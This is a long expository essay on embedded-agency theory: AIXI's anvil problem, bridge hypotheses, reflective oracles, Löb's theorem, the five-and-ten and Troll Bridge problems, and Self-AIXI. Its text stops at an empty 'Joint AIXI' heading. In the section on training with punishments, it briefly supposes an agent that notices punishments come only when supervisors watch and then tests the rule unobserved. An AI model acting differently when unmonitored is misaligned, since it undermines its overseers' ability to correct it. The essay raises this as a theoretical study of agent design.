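AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, which rejects programs that have made wrong predictions and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. This method is so powerful that one might expect it to work out what an anvil would do to AIXI. Bensinger considers several ways of helping it do so.

One approach is to give the agent a sensor that scans its own transistors. The agent could learn to predict the sensor's readings, and how they change when the computer gets hot. It would still have no hypothesis in which damage to the transistors changed its future decisions.

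Another is to add programs that can halt, or that can output a special symbol for death. Let $q$ be the shortest program that fits everything the agent has observed and predicts that life will go on much as before. Suppose that adding the rule "halt when an anvil hits the computer" takes $k$ more bits. The weight of the longer program relative to the shorter one is

$$\frac{2^{-(\ell(q)+k)}}{2^{-\ell(q)}}=2^{-k}$$

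If $k$ is 20, this is about one in a million. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the agent's experience can't have changed the ratio. The first observation that could change it would come after the anvil had landed. An agent that compared only these two programs would drop the anvil if it expected to gain more than about a millionth of its future reward by doing so.

A third suggestion is to train the agent with small punishments. A supervisor could reduce the reward as the agent approached a cliff, or let it experience minor damage, such as having its right arm slowed by a magnet on a fuse. Bensinger objects that this teaches the agent what its supervisors consider dangerous, which may not include every real danger. The agent might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It would then make sense for the agent to go to the edge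 of the cliff when nobody was watching and see whether the rule still held.

People have never experienced their own deaths, but they see others die and conclude that they are mortal too. AIXI can't class itself with other agents as easily, because it considers only computable programs and is not computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include an exact copy of AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but it exceeds the length limit on the programs it considers. One commenter on Bensinger's post asked whether two identical agents could learn to recognise each other if they had first studied themselves in mirrors. Another replied that an agent would not learn about death by watching its twin being destroyed, because its own inputs would continue and the accident would be just another observation. The first commenter then proposed letting several AIXItls also read one another's inputs. If an anvil fell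 on one, the others would read garbage from it and might infer that anvils were bad for machines of their kind.

In another example from the same discussion, which is harder to answer, one AIXI runs on machines in several cities that share all their data. When a machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn from this to protect the remaining machines, and perhaps to expect that losing the last one would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death. He had cited people not dropping anvils on their own heads as a sign that a better design is possible. A commenter replied that their own children would have done the equivalent without constant supervision. Bensinger agreed that the right design might be necessary but not sufficient.

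### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposes instead that the agent learn the link that AIXI takes for granted. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), an agent called Cai believes it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid. Tiles are black, white or grey and change according to fixed laws. Cai sees only four patches of colour, each cyan, yellow or magenta, and takes them to represent the four neighbouring tiles.

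Two hypotheses fit what Cai has seen so far but predict different experiences next. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, but the laws of the grid are complicated, because the rule that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades has several exceptions for tiles caught between others. Under Hypothesis B, the swapping rule has no exceptions, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. Each hypothesis has a physical part, which describes how the grid behaves, and a bridge hypothesis, which links states of the grid to Cai's experiences.

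A bridge hypothesis can also connect an agent to its own hardware. An AI with a microscope might discover that its processor contains transistors with positive and negative voltages, and then try to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its own data. It could similarly hypothesize that its decisions are the output of a particular chip.

This would change how the agent reasons about the anvil. If it has seen anvils crush other chips, it can already predict that the anvil will crush this one. If its bridge hypothesis also identifies its decisions with this chip's output, it can conclude that it will make no more decisions after that. The agent does not need the extra rule that added $k$ bits, because its own death now follows from ordinary physics.

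A drawback of bridges is that the agent has to weigh the simplicity of the universe against the simplicity of the bridge. One obvious scheme would give a universe $u$ with a bridge $b$ the weight $2^{-\ell(u)-\ell(b)}$, so that added complexity in either part counted equally. Bensinger warns that if the agent penalizes complicated bridges too little, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some experience. If it penalizes them too much, it may conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

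Bensinger concedes that he has no mathematical proof that any such scheme would do better than AIXI. His *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) adds that a framework suited to one kind of brain might fail after an upgrade, such as extending the visual cortex onto new hardware. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed a more formal approach called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explains in episode *14* of the AXRP podcast (2022). Roughly, it replaces the question of which object the agent is with the question of which programs, including the agent's own, the universe is running.

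### Death as missing probability

AIXI may already have a way to represent death. Normally the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter note that in the mathematics behind AIXI they often add up to less, because the interaction may end. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2016 that the shortfall should count as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

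$$P(\text{death}\mid h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the next action. If the percepts that could follow a jump have a total probability of 0.2, the agent gives itself an 80% chance of dying. A dead agent collects no further reward, so death has the same value as a state in which every reward is zero.

This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on an apparently arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 on each of its next ten steps. Staying alive is then worth 10 and certain death is worth 0. Subtracting 2 from every reward would normally make no difference to which action is best. But here it makes staying alive worth −10 while death is still worth 0, so the agent should choose death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved that such changes of scale can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

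They also proved that an agent becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it lives. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it will never die and that it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. At first it puts its risk of dying on the next step at 5%. After it survives twenty steps, it gives the more dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 0.11, and its estimated risk has fallen to 1.1%. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, but an agent can never observe its own death, which is the outcome that would raise the estimate.

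The proposal gives AIXI a way to represent the end of its experiences, which critics had said it lacked. AIXI may still not associate that end with anvils, because the association depends on which programs are short. The missing probability also does not represent damage to the mind of an agent that survives.

### Learning from tampering

Cole Wyeth has argued in later defences of AIXI that nobody has rigorously shown that it would destroy itself. It might, for example, come to treat its hardware as a useful ally and so protect it. Wyeth says Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly looked after their bodies.

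Wyeth's own proposal concerns how AIXI should interpret its past. Suppose AIXI chooses to move its arm left, but an engineer's electrode makes the computer send the command "right". The record now contains the action "right", followed by an image of the arm moving right, so AIXI has nothing to explain. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly, since the friend's mistakes are not evidence of anything unusual about the game.

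Wyeth's revised agent ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. It works out that it chose "left", sees that the arm moved right, and has to find a reason for the difference. Let $f$ be the rule by which the electrodes alter actions, $\mu$ the ordinary environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment that includes the electrodes. Wyeth proves that

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

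The left-hand side is the value the revised agent $\pi_{\text{off}}$ achieves while the electrodes alter its actions. The right-hand side is the value ordinary AIXI achieves if the alterations are part of its environment. The revised agent therefore copes with tampering as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of its environment.

The argument from electrodes to anvils is less formal. If engineers tamper gently with the agent's computer in enough different ways, the agent should learn that physical events there can alter its actions. The simplest extension of that pattern is that a falling anvil would alter them permanently. This is a better version of learning from minor damage, because the agent learns how its hardware affects its actions instead of how its supervisors react. It still depends on careful engineers early on, and Wyeth grants that the agent never literally believes that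 its choices depend on its computer. Wyeth also sees a possible side effect. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, so after an upgrade it might mistake its earlier, worse decisions for tampering.

### An agent made of bits on a tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the fixed link altogether in their 2012 paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, giving up the separate agent in stages. They first allowed the environment to modify the agent's program, then made the environment run that program too, so that the environment's limits on memory and time also applied to the agent. In the final, extreme model, the agent is only bits on the universe's tape.

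The designer's problem is then to choose the best string to start with. In outline, it is

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\ell(\pi)\le l}\;\sum_h \rho(h\mid\pi)\,u(h)$$

where $l$ is the number of bits available, $\rho(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability of a history $h$ of the universe if it starts with the string $\pi$ in place, and $u(h)$ is how good that history is. The anvil now needs no special treatment. It overwrites some bits, the universe carries on, and $u$ scores the result.

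The formula refers to the agent only at the first moment. The universe may then copy, scatter or erase the original bits, and the formula doesn't depend on which later bits count as the same agent. The designer's measure $u$ applies to the whole history, so the definition of success doesn't include an answer to "which part of the world am I?", though an agent might still need one to succeed.

Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little is strongest here. AIXI's formula at least describes a way to learn and plan, even though no computer could carry it out. Orseau and Ring's formula ranks strings of bits by their results, without describing how a good string would reason. The best string may well contain a self-model, since a machine that can recognise its own hardware has an obvious advantage in avoiding anvils. To find out, someone would have to solve the maximisation,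 and the framework doesn't help with that.

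## The limits and dangers of knowing one's own program

A machine that has recognised its own hardware could then examine the program running on it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it could ever model itself completely: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Whether this is true depends on what the model must include. A description of the agent's program is much easier to store than a record of everything in its memory. A simulation that predicts what the agent will do before it acts is different from both.

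### A program that contains its own source

It is possible to write a program that prints its own source code. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The obvious method fails, because a program that stored its whole text in quotation marks would also have to store the quoted text, and so on without end. A quine stores only part of itself and rebuilds the rest. The same trick works in English:

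> Write the following phrase and then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase and then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces a copy of it. The words inside the quotation marks are data, and the words outside are a rule for using the data twice.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, his second recursion theorem. Let $f$ be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some other input $x$. Then there is a program $e$ that behaves as if someone had handed it its own text:

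$$e(x)=f(e,x)$$

To construct it, let $d(p)$ be the program $p$ with its own text fixed as its first input. Let $q$ be the program that, given $p$ and $x$, computes $f(d(p),x)$. Then $e=d(q)$ has the required property, because running $e$ on $x$ means running $q$ on its own text and $x$, which gives $f(d(q),x)=f(e,x)$.

The procedure $f$ could count the characters in the program, look for bugs in it or search for proofs about what it will do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that the same technique can give two programs access to each other's source code. A shopping program of 2,000 characters would roughly double in length, so an agent can quite easily store its own complete program.

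An agent can know its own program without knowing what follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine how a game would end if both sides played perfectly, but nobody knows what that result is.

### A record of the agent's current state

Demski and Garrabrant's slogan holds for memory. A controller with 8 bits of memory can be in any of $2^8=256$ states. If it uses 5 of those bits to record its own state, the record can take only 32 values, so at least one value must stand for eight or more states. A record that used all 8 bits would leave no memory for consulting it. Writing the record also changes the memory it is supposed to describe.

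A quine avoids this difficulty because it only has to reproduce one text, which its author knows in advance. The record, by contrast, has to be right for whatever state the controller is in.

The limit applies only to self-models that include every detail. If the controller never visits more than 32 of its states, five bits are enough to identify the current one. A larger agent could save a full snapshot of its memory to an external disk, but the snapshot would be out of date by the time the agent read it. If the disk counts as part of the agent, the agent has also grown, and the snapshot no longer covers all of it. An agent could also store only its source code and work out particular facts about itself when it needs them.

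### Predicting one's own choice

An agent that has its own source code might try running it to see what it will do. If the program begins by simulating itself, each simulation starts another, and the agent never reaches a decision. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the same loop between two players who each try to run the other's program.

No shortcut for predicting an agent's behavior works for every agent. Suppose that a predictor $P$ takes the text of any robot's program and always correctly outputs "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, an engineer can write a robot that runs $P$ on its own source code and then goes the other way, which contradicts the assumption that $P$ is always correct. Faster hardware would not help, because the contradiction does not depend on how fast $P$ runs.

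Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states, even in a world governed by classical physics. Donald MacKay made a related point about people in 1960. Even if a person's brain is completely deterministic, a prediction of her choice is based on the state of her brain before she hears the prediction, and believing it would change that state. The prediction could allow for this change and come true if she believed it. But MacKay held that she would be equally right not to believe it, because then it might not come true.

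Both arguments allow an observer to predict what the agent will do, as long as the observer doesn't tell the agent. A technician with a faster computer could run a copy of the contrary robot's program and see which way it will go. The contradiction arises only when the robot has the prediction and acts against it.

Most agents do not defy predictions about themselves. Someone who predicts that she will order her usual coffee is generally right. A robot that always went where it was predicted to go would make either prediction true, but, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, whoever supplied the predictions could then control the robot by choosing which one to announce. The robot's best protection is its initial pattern of responses to predictions, because that pattern determines which predictions can come true.

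### Treating oneself as a black box

An agent can avoid these problems by treating itself as a black box in its world model. The model then records what each action leads to, but not how the agent chooses its actions. AIXI's world model is of this kind, and so is the transition table that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices.

An agent that models its own workings as a black box can still do many tasks, but it can't use evidence about what is inside the box. If a technician tells a robot that its processor makes arithmetic mistakes above 40 °C, the robot needs some representation of its processor to see why it should plan its route through the shade.

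A black box also makes it hard for an agent to recognise copies of itself. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that evaluates each possible policy by plugging it into a description of the world and seeing what happens. This gives correct values when the payoff depends only on what the agent does. But he is interested in agents that can use logic to discover that something else in the world is running their program. An agent can deduce that a second robot will make the same choice for the same reasons only by reasoning about both its own program and the other robot's.

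### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

A probabilistic forecast can be right about the contrary robot, although no yes-or-no forecast can. Fallenstein and colleagues use this to define a device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program will ever stop. It could predict any ordinary program, but not in general a program that also consults a halting oracle. A reflective oracle $O$ takes a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1 and may itself consult $O$, together with a threshold $p$. It reports whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$:

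$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, either answer is acceptable and the oracle may choose between them at random, with any odds.

Now let $M$ be a program that queries the oracle about itself, with a threshold of one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were below one half, $M$ would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1 and $x$ would be 1, a contradiction. If $x$ were above one half, $x$ would have to be 0 by the same reasoning. So $x$ must be one half. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, and both conditions hold. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3 and $M$ would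 output 1 with probability 0.7.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for every such program at once, and they show how an agent could use it to make decisions. Suppose that action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15, which the agent values at $u(0)=1$ and $u(1)=0.75$. The agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=0.375$$

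and asks whether this is above one half. It is not, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. The agent never needs a separate forecast of its own choice, because the oracle's answer is the choice.

The world in these calculations can contain other agents that consult the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, the loser would always have a reason to switch. Players with a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium also has an oracle that produces it, so when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the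 players reach.

No ordinary computer could run a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some of them are limit-computable, meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the oracle's answer, without any signal that they had settled. The assumption that all the players share one oracle is harder to justify, since nothing obvious would make separately built agents break ties the same way. Reflective oracles are still useful in theory, and researchers have used them to build versions of AIXI whose hypotheses can include other AIXIs.

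### Löb's theorem

A reflective oracle makes self-prediction consistent, but an agent can still reach a bad outcome by reasoning correctly about itself. This problem arises from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Statements about programs and proofs can be encoded as statements about numbers, so the system can prove things about what is provable in it. In plain words, Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", this is

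$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

The system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. An essay in Inference explains that this is surprising because, if the axioms are sound, everything the system proves is true.

The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence built much like a quine. Let $L$ be the sentence "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", and suppose that $L$ is provable. The system can then prove that $L$ is provable, and it can prove that $P$ follows from this, so it can prove $P$. By the theorem's assumption, if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$, which is what $L$ states. This argument is therefore a proof of $L$. Since $L$ is provable, $P$ follows.

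Löb's theorem can help agents as well as harm them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed. This version lets agents that can write proofs about one another cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The theorem also underlies the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty agents have in trusting their successors. More surprisingly, it can cause problems for a lone agent that only has to pick up the larger of two bills.

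### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It has the source code of its own program and of its universe, which simply pays out the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\;\wedge\;(A=10\rightarrow U=y)$$

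where $A$ is the bill the agent takes, $U$ is the money it gets, and $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This is less safe than it looks, even though taking the five is obviously not better. The arrow in these sentences is the "if" of formal logic, where "if $A$ then $B$" is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. If the agent takes the five, then "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" are both true.

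Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. With enough time, the agent will find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the five.
3. It will then get 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. It will not take the ten, so the second half of $P$ is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's formal system can prove this much from the source code.
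6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every step in it is correct. The agent gets the wrong answer because it treats a logical conditional as a description of what would happen if it acted differently. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent takes the five only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

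*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler version of the problem. An agent choosing between drinking coffee and killing itself adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I will; otherwise I'll drink coffee". A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof therefore exists. The rule is clearly mad, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the two bills follows a similar rule, but the comparison of payoffs makes this harder to see.

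Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example by making the agent take the ten by default and the five if it finds a proof. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both bills are worth and takes the better one. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs have a short proof from the universe's source code.

In a more complicated universe, the agent may find the spurious proof first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) supposes that the universe carries out a long calculation before paying out the ten. The honest proof has to include this calculation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof can leave it out because it doesn't depend on what happens when the agent takes the ten. The same essay describes an agent that accepts a recommendation from an outside source if it comes with a valid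 proof. The source can make the agent choose the five using only valid proofs, so checking an adviser's logic is not enough to make the advice safe.

### The self-knowledge that does the damage

To reach the bad choice, the agent needs to know the order in which it searches for proofs as well as its source code. This is because, as Benson-Tilsen points out, the argument includes a step from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find this proof before any other".

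For each action, the agent in his model goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this much". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. An imaginary oracle tells it which sentences are provable. Suppose the first payoff it checks is 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. If it were provable that the agent won't take the ten, every conditional beginning "if I take the ten" would be provable too. The agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and would take the five. So a proof that it won't take the ten would make that sentence true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

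Now suppose the agent checks the payoff of 10 first for both bills. A proof that it won't take the ten would lead it to record a payoff of 10 for the ten. It would record at most 10 for the five. Benson-Tilsen's agent breaks ties in favour of the later action on its list, which here is the ten, so it would take the ten and the formal system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten because it pays more.

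Benson-Tilsen proves that only this optimistic order guarantees the best choice in his model when the designer knows the possible actions and payoffs but not which action leads to which payoff. Checking the best possible payoff first has the same effect as a rule others had already proposed, under which the agent acts against any proof about its own choice.

### Acting against the proof

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), by Vladimir Slepnev, describes an agent that checks, before comparing payoffs, whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. Slepnev presents this rule, which Vladimir Nesov had formulated earlier that year, as a way to "play chicken with the universe".

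In the example with the two bills, the universe's source code is enough to prove that taking the ten pays 10. If there were also a proof that taking the ten pays 0, the two would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, since it can't get both amounts. But the rule would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no spurious proof about the ten, and in practice the agent compares 5 with 10 and never has to apply the rule.

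The rule seems to work by sabotaging the agent's self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen regards this as unattractive, and it is unclear to him whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. It also carries over badly to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent would evaluate the ten by conditioning on taking it:

$$\Pr(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{\Pr(U=10\text{ and }A=10)}{\Pr(A=10)}$$

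If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this is zero divided by zero. The obvious probabilistic rule is to take any action whose probability is zero, but Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework the rule might give such an action only an infinitesimal probability.

### Adding uncertainty or random choices

If an agent has a little doubt about what it will do, perhaps because its hardware might fail, it avoids the division by zero, but its probabilities can still be useless for choosing an action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it did go right, it would be malfunctioning and would probably do other harmful things as well. The agent therefore predicts that going right would be a disaster and keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better.

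Forcing the agent to explore gives it better evidence. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$, such as 1%, so over many rounds it takes each bill often enough to learn the payoff. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat the random choices as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary ones.

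A low rate of exploration makes the estimates unreliable. *Musings on Exploration* notes that conditioning on an action of probability $p$ multiplies errors by $1/p$. With a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. A higher rate would improve the estimates, but the agent would take the worse bill more often.

Even perfect estimates can be misleading, because doing something at random may have different results from doing it consistently. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer might be unable to foresee a single random theft and might not find it worth punishing, so theft looks profitable during exploration. But if the agent therefore decided to steal whenever it could, the interviewer would see this in its code and never hire it.

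### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that defeats both repairs. In *Troll Bridge*'s version, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. For an agent that takes any action it is certain it won't take, this means crossing because it had assigned crossing a probability of zero.

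The agent reasons as follows. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway. Since I give provable statements a probability of one, I must expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. I can't have chosen to cross for its expected value, so I must have assigned crossing a probability of zero. The troll will then blow up the bridge, and crossing will yield −10. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades through the stream.

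The agent would have crossed safely as long as its logic is consistent. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point, so it isn't being cautious about the risk that its logic is inconsistent. If the troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason, a similar proof works against an exploring agent. *Troll Bridge* reports that an agent with a more realistic way of learning about logic might cross successfully for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

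A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was quite sane, because the agent would cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the bridge really would explode. The reply compares this to choosing a move in chess. A player who thinks "I'd have to be mad to play that, so the rest of my moves would be terrible" has not found anything wrong with the move. She has to work out what the move leads to before she can tell whether playing it would be mad.

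*Troll Bridge* also describes an agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about itself. A troll that punishes its random crossings can stop it from learning that the bridge is safe. But if the agent starts out expecting the crossing to go well, it crosses, and no proof can change that. The logical agent has no such way out, because it can't cross the bridge if it follows the rule against certainty, and it is open to spurious proofs about the two bills if it doesn't.

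Other repairs have the agent reason less directly about its own choice. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent imagine copies of itself, identical except that each takes a fixed action, and compare how well they do. This handles the choice between the two bills, but a commenter objected that it brings back the separation between agent and world that the problem was meant to exclude. If the agent is part of its environment, it has to know which parts of the environment to replace with each copy.

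*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) instead defends ordinary conditional probabilities. It argues that if an agent's estimate of what an action would lead to differs from its estimate conditional on taking the action, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The essay still treats Troll Bridge as a real and worrying problem for agents that reason this way.

People easily take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who tries to imagine taking the five might invent an absurd explanation, such as having gone blind, but would still see that she would end up with less money. Nobody has yet turned whatever reasoning people use here into a general method that also gets the agent across the bridge.

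### Whether a deliberator should predict her choice

Philosophers had already asked whether someone deciding what to do should have a view about how likely she is to choose each option. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of a decision should not include the agent's probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar position with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

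One argument for this view concerns betting. Suppose Ana is choosing between tea and coffee, and someone offers to sell her a ticket that pays \$10 if she has tea. The most she will pay for a ticket like this usually shows how likely she thinks the event is. But here the ticket gives her a \$10 reason to have tea. If she has only a slight preference between the drinks, she should be willing to pay nearly \$10 even if she had been leaning towards coffee.

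Levi also argued that if Ana is sure she will choose rationally and knows that tea is the rational choice, she must be sure that she won't have coffee. She then doesn't regard coffee as possible, so it is no longer one of her options, and the advice to choose the better option rules nothing out. The agent with the two bills is in a similar position when it can prove that it won't take the ten.

The main reply is that the betting argument only shows that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. A thermometer that warms the water gives a false reading, but the water still has a temperature. In 2002, Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce both argued that people can predict their own choices, as did Alan Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* in 2016. Ana's friends may be 90% sure that she will have tea, and it seems she could agree with them and still go on comparing the drinks. The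 argument from certainty doesn't apply to her, because a 90% chance of tea leaves coffee possible.

This reply seems right about people. It works less well for an idealised agent that knows its own source code, because standard probability theory requires the agent to give every logical truth a probability of one, and what its program outputs on a given input is a logical truth. The agent therefore cannot give its own action a probability of 90%, or follow Spohn's advice and have no opinion. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how an agent should reason when it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. An agent that reasoned this way could have its complete program in memory and still be unsure which bill it was going to take.

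## Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that can't work out its next action from its source code can still learn what it tends to do by observing its past actions. For example, a person might leave early for the station because she knows she usually stops for coffee. Several variants of AIXI learn a model of their own behaviour in this way, but they differ in whether that model affects what they do next.

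### Self-AIXI

AIXI evaluates an action by working out the best choice at every later step and assuming that it will make it. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its later choices instead. Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments. It also has a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. After it takes an action $a$, each candidate policy $\pi$ gains or loses weight depending on how well it predicted that action:

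$$\omega(\pi\mid h,a)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\omega$ is the policy's weight, and $\zeta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the whole mixture assigned to the action. Self-AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$, which is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects each value estimate using the next one.

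Suppose a robot plays the same short game many times. Going left earns 4 points. Going right leads to a room with a button, which pays 10 points if the robot presses it. Once AIXI knows the game, it goes right, because it assumes that it will press the button. Self-AIXI multiplies the 10 points by the probability that $\zeta$ assigns to pressing the button. If that probability is 30%, going right is worth only 3 points, so Self-AIXI goes left.

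If the robot did enter the room, it would press the button, since 10 points are better than none. After a few presses, its self-model would predict the next press, and the robot would start going right. It would have found the best policy without planning more than one step ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that human planning is arguably similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

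A robot that always goes left never sees itself press the button. It might infer from its choices elsewhere that it takes whichever option gives more reward, but nothing guarantees this inference. Kim and Lee (2026) write in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality rests on unjustified assumptions, which they replace with random exploration.

If the robot makes 10% of its decisions by tossing a coin, it goes right at least one time in twenty. It then learns that it presses the button 95% of the time, so going right is worth 9.5 points. It still sometimes goes left or ignores the button, so it averages about 9.2 points a game, compared with 10 for AIXI. Kim and Lee prove that, in general, Self-AIXI with exploration eventually performs close to AIXI, with a gap that depends on how often it explores.

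### The grain of truth in a self-model

These proofs also require $\zeta$ to give some weight to the policy that Self-AIXI follows. This is the grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent's own behaviour, and it is hard to meet because the policy depends on the list of candidates. Suppose an engineer works out Self-AIXI's policy, notices that it is missing from the list and adds it. This slightly changes the mixture's predictions, so Self-AIXI may act differently and may no longer follow the added policy.

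The engineer needs a list of policies that includes the policy of the agent using the list. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Catt and colleagues did not show that such a list exists. Reflective oracles provide one. If the list contains every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, then it includes Self-AIXI's policy, because Self-AIXI is itself such a program.

An earlier agent, reflective AIXI, uses the same method for environments. The agent and its hypotheses are all programs with access to the same oracle, so its hypotheses, unlike ordinary AIXI's, can include a world with a second such agent. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a real program could approximate it. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power has no need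 to think faster, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

### Joint AIXI

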